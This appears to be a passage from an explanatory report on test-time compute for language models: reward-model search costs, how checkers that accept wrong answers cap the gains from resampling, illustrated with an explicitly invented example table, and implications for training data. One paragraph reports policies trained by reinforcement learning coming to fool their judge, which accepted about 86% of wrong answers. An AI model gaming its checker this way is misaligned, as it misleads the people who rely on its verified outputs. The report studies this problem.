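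Chen and colleagues then chose the interval for each difficulty level using a separate set of problems. With 64 candidates per question, their search reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-n, and used about half as much compute as either. Their largest reported gain over best-of-n, 3.6 points, came from choosing the interval on the test problems themselves.

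Most of the saving came from the policy, which wrote fewer tokens because only the surviving candidates continued after each check. The researchers' estimate understates the reward model's compute, because it counts each score as if the model had read a single token. If the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model reads every token that the 7-billion-parameter policy writes, it uses about 18% of the total compute, instead of less than 1%.

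Chen and colleagues found that a larger reward model that checked every second step did better than a small one that checked every step when compute was plentiful, but worse when compute was limited. They also revisited a question Cobbe and colleagues had asked in 2021, whether the policy or the reward model should be the larger of the two, and found that the answer depended on the search method. In beam search, a large policy with a small reward model did clearly better, as in the earlier study. In a variant that explores more varied solutions, a small policy with a large reward model was generally more accurate.

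### Why wrong answers limit the value of more samples

A resampling system samples answers from the policy until the checker accepts one. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more sampling cannot raise accuracy above the share of accepted answers that are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed how much this limit matters in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

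In this invented example, a policy faces 50 easy problems, which it solves in 90% of attempts, and 50 hard ones, which it solves in 1%. The checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The last two columns subtract a penalty for each wrong answer the system returns.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 4 |
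|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 2.7 | 42.8 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 50.2 | 5.1 | 45.2 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 19.3 | 34.2 | −23.8 |
| 100 | 58.1 | 41.8 | 16.3 | −109.0 |

The system solves almost all the easy problems within two attempts. Later attempts go to the hard ones, where about five in six accepted answers are wrong. Even with unlimited compute, the system gets only about 58 problems right, fewer than the 60 that a stronger model solves on its first attempt.

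In the same example, a better checker is worth more compute when the policy makes many attempts. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the limit would rise from 58 correct answers to 75. With a single attempt, the number of correct answers would stay at 45.5, and the better checker would only reduce the number of wrong ones. This fits Singhi and colleagues' results, where careful checking was worth the compute only after the policy had written many solutions.

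Stroebl and colleagues found this limit in real models. They used the original tests from two programming benchmarks as the checker and much more thorough tests to determine whether programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Even with unlimited sampling, several weak models could not match the accuracy GPT-4o achieved with a single attempt.

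When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task. At lower penalties, the best number varied widely between models, and the researchers could not identify why.

A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, removes this limit. Rejecting some correct answers does less harm at test time, because the policy can usually produce another correct one. Extra verdicts from a judge raise the limit only if its mistakes vary from one verdict to the next.

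### What carries over to training

Some of these findings also apply to training, because many developers build training data by keeping only the answers that a checker accepts. In the example above, about 6% of accepted answers are wrong with one attempt per problem, and 27% with up to ten. Using more compute to collect answers to hard problems can therefore make the data worse, unless the developer also improves the checker.

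At test time, each answer a given policy writes to a given problem has the same chance of fooling the checker, however many it writes. Reinforcement learning can raise that chance. In Wang's runs, one judge came to accept about 86% of its policy's wrong answers. If the checker in the example accepted wrong answers at that rate, only about one in 85 accepted answers to the hard problems would be correct, assuming the policy still solved them in 1% of attempts.

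The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy may become harder to check as it improves, even without exploitation. They compared different models, not one model during training. Still, a developer who tests a judge only on the starting policy's answers could easily overestimate how well the judge will work later.

The compute shares also need adjusting for training, which includes updating the policy. If a judge the same size as the policy reads each answer and writes eight verdicts, each twice as long as the answer, it uses about 94% of the compute at test time but about 77% in a training step with a reference pass.

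Rejecting correct answers is a bigger problem in training than at test time, because each rejection lowers the reward for correct work. A judge strict enough to be useful for choosing answers could therefore slow the policy's learning.
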